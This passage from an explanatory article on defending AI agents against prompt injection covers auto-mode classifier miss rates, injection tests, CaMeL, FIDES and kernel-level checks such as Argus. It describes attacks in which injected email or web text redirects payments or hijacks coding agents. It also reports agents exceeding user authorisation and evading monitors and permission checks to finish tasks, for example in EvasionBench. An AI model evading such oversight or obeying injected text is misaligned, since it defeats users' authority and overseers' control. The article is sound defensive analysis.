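The error rates depend heavily on the tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately unclear about how much the agent could change. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 142 of the 253 actions went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of those (81.0%) through. It also blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions.

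Part of the problem was that file edits inside the project never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70.3% of the actions it did check. The tasks were meant to be hard, so 81.0% is not a typical rate, and neither is 17%. The results still suggest that auto mode is a poor safeguard when the request is vague.

Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety. Across Apollo's synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so also asking a typical tester to approve commands would have helped very little. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

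### Auto mode against injections

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports browser tests in Claude Cowork with 110 scenarios and 10 attempts at each, arranged so that the model always encountered the attack. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded, across 10 scenarios. With auto mode, none succeeded. For the older Claude Fable 5, the success rate fell from 6.04% without safeguards to 0.09% with auto mode.

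This result covers the probes and the classifier together, so it can't show how much either contributed. Cowork always runs the probes, so no customer would have faced the higher rate. With no successes in 110 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 3%. Above all, Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them without revising them to get past auto mode.

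A test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs has a similar limit. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks switched off, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. The effect of such a check is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review.

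In August 2026, Embrace The Red's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* reported that a malicious website got past auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, found that releases in early September narrowed what auto mode approves but came with no claim that they stop the attack. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports Anthropic's position that auto mode is a convenience that uses a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. Willison concludes that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox.

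### Two models with different powers

Auto mode still depends on a model judging each call correctly. Data-flow control instead records where every value came from and applies fixed rules to those records.

The idea grew out of a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model with no tools reads the email. The harness saves the quarantined model's output under a name such as `$amount`, and the privileged model uses only that name, so it can request a payment of `$amount` without reading the email.

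If the email contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the supplier register, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything. But the email can still affect the arguments of a tool call. The quarantined model might return a stranger's account number, and the privileged model would pass it to the payment tool without reading it.

Anthropic describes a related use of sub-agents, which a main agent starts for part of a task. A sub-agent can read the outside text and return structured facts instead of the text. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts those facts more than an ordinary tool result, since the sub-agent may have followed an injected instruction.

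### CaMeL and the Harbour Paper invoice

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds rules about where arguments may come from. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a complete program. For the invoice, it might write:

```python
email = read_email(sender="Harbour Paper", date="today")
invoice = extract(email, fields=["number", "lines"])
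total = calculate(invoice.lines)
supplier = find_supplier("Harbour Paper")
prepare_payment(supplier.id, invoice.number, total,
                "EUR", supplier.account)
```

At this point no model has read the email. An interpreter then runs the program line by line. The function `extract` calls the quarantined model, which fills in the invoice's number and lines and can do nothing else.

The interpreter labels each value with its sources. If it computes a value from *a* and *b*, the result inherits the sources of both:

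src(*f*(*a*, *b*)) = src(*a*) ∪ src(*b*)

The developer writes the rules for each tool in terms of these labels. For example, `prepare_payment` might run only if

src(account) ⊆ {request, register}

| Value | Sources | Use in the payment call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice number | Request, email | Allowed |
| Total | Request, email | Allowed, and the approver sees it |
| Account from the register | Request, register | Allowed |
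| Account copied from the email | Request, email | Blocked as the account |

Now suppose the email asks for payment to a new account. The program already exists, so the email can't add a step to it. The email may mislead the quarantined model, but the program takes the account number from the register, so the draft contains ACCT-3310. If the privileged model had mistakenly written a program that took the account number from the email, the label would have stopped the payment call.

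CaMeL also labels each value with the people who may read it. A value that combines two others is open only to people who may read both. If the supplier register is for employees only, the interpreter blocks any call that would send part of it to Harbour Paper. This rule keeps private data from reaching an outsider even when an agent has all three capabilities of the lethal trifecta.

### What CaMeL guarantees

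CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add calls to the program or put a value from a forbidden source into a protected argument, even if the email completely misleads the quarantined model. No amount of training can guarantee this. But CaMeL's guarantee depends on several assumptions.

The user's request must be trustworthy. If the employee pastes the email into the request, or runs a prompt that an attacker sent, the privileged model reads the attacker's text and may build it into the program. Tool descriptions must be trustworthy too, because the privileged model uses them to write the program. The register must be correct, and the developer's rules must cover every argument that matters.

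A program can also contain a condition, such as preparing the payment only if the invoice is due this week. The email's contents can then determine whether the program prepares the payment, but they can't add a third outcome.

False data can still mislead the agent within an allowed program. If the email lists the 12 boxes of paper at €28.50 each instead of €18.50, the calculator correctly returns €549.00. The draft goes to the right account, but the amount is €120.00 too high. This breaks no rule about sources, because the email was supposed to supply the prices. Catching the error requires a different check, such as comparing the invoice with the original order.

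### FIDES and other designs

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2025, uses similar labels but lets the agent plan one step at a time. It labels the planning model's context as well as individual values. Once the model reads an untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is labeled untrusted, so the harness can refuse a payment call.

To avoid this, FIDES can store the email in a variable without showing it to the planner. A quarantined model can then answer a narrow question about the email, such as whether the invoice is in euros. An attacker can convey far less through a yes-or-no answer than through a paragraph, though the answer can still be false.

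FIDES suits tasks where the next step depends on a trusted result, because its planner can read that result before continuing. CaMeL's program has to provide for such cases in advance. Both systems need someone to decide which sources to trust and which tool calls could do harm.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by researchers from several companies and universities, sets out six designs. They share the principle that untrusted text should not be able to trigger a consequential action. Two are the two-model pattern and a version in which the model writes a program, as in CaMeL. The other four are simpler:

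| Design | Restriction | On the invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads the results | It can start "prepare payment" but can't explain what happened |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of calls before reading any result | The email can't add a call but may change the account |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A malicious invoice can't change how another model reads the next one |
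| Context minimisation | The harness removes text that the model no longer needs | The email is gone before the model writes its reply |

### What the restrictions cost

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, partly because the model has to write and sometimes correct a program. Most companies would probably accept fewer completed tasks and higher token use to protect a payment that could go to a thief, but they might not for a question about office hours.

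Progent's main drawback is that it needs a person to approve some updates. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained useful with the rules in place, and sending 6% of updates to a person seems manageable. But these are the least obvious cases, and the approver has to judge whether a request for more permission comes from the user's task or from an attack.

An agent limited to the steps a user spells out can't finish some tasks. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which asks it to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The user's request mentions neither step, so the agent has to take them from the email. Another email in the same inbox might ask the agent to forward everything to a stranger. Both instructions reach the agent as text in tool results, and they differ only in that the user wants it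 to follow Alice's.

A fixed plan works poorly when an agent's next step depends on what it has just read. An agent that repairs software chooses the next file after reading an error message, and the message may suggest a command that nobody could have predicted. Zhao and colleagues call CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents that choose their calls as they go. They were promoting an alternative, but their objection follows from CaMeL's design.

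Most of AgentDojo's tasks are short, so its completion rates may understate the loss on longer work. AgentDyn, a 2026 test set, focuses on open-ended tasks that the agent can finish only by following some of the instructions in outside text. Most of the defences its developers tried either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

### Enforcement in the operating system

Rules on tool calls can miss what happens after a call starts. When an agent runs a script, the harness receives one command, but the script may open hundreds of files and start other programs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles all of those actions.

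Agents sometimes get around checks even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's monitoring found that Fable 5.1 got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs examined. Crosley describes EvasionBench, a September 2026 test with 50 tasks that each required an action a monitor had forbidden. With three tries per task, agents got around the monitor in up to 88% of cases. They knew the monitor was there, and ordinary pressure to finish the task was enough to make them evade it.

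Kashyap and colleagues therefore put their defence, Argus, in the Linux kernel. It records what the user asked for and compares each sensitive action, such as opening a file or a network connection, with that request. It uses simple rules for common cases and a slower analysis of meaning for unclear ones. Argus stops only the offending process and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can continue another way. If it has to stop processes too often, it ends the session.

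The team tested Argus with four models in 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones. It stopped 61.1% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the model, and 74.1% on average. The agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness.

Argus checks actions in the kernel, which makes the check hard to avoid because every program on the computer needs the kernel to open a file. The check can still be wrong, since it depends on interpreting whether an action fits a request in ordinary language. Two other kernel systems, ActPlane and ContractWarden, use rules written in advance. These are more predictable, but whoever writes them has to know what the task will require.

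Some harms are also hard to detect from the kernel. If the invoice assistant submits a draft with the wrong account, the operating system may record only an ordinary connection to the bank. The harness or the bank has to check the account against the supplier register, because software there can read the payment's fields.
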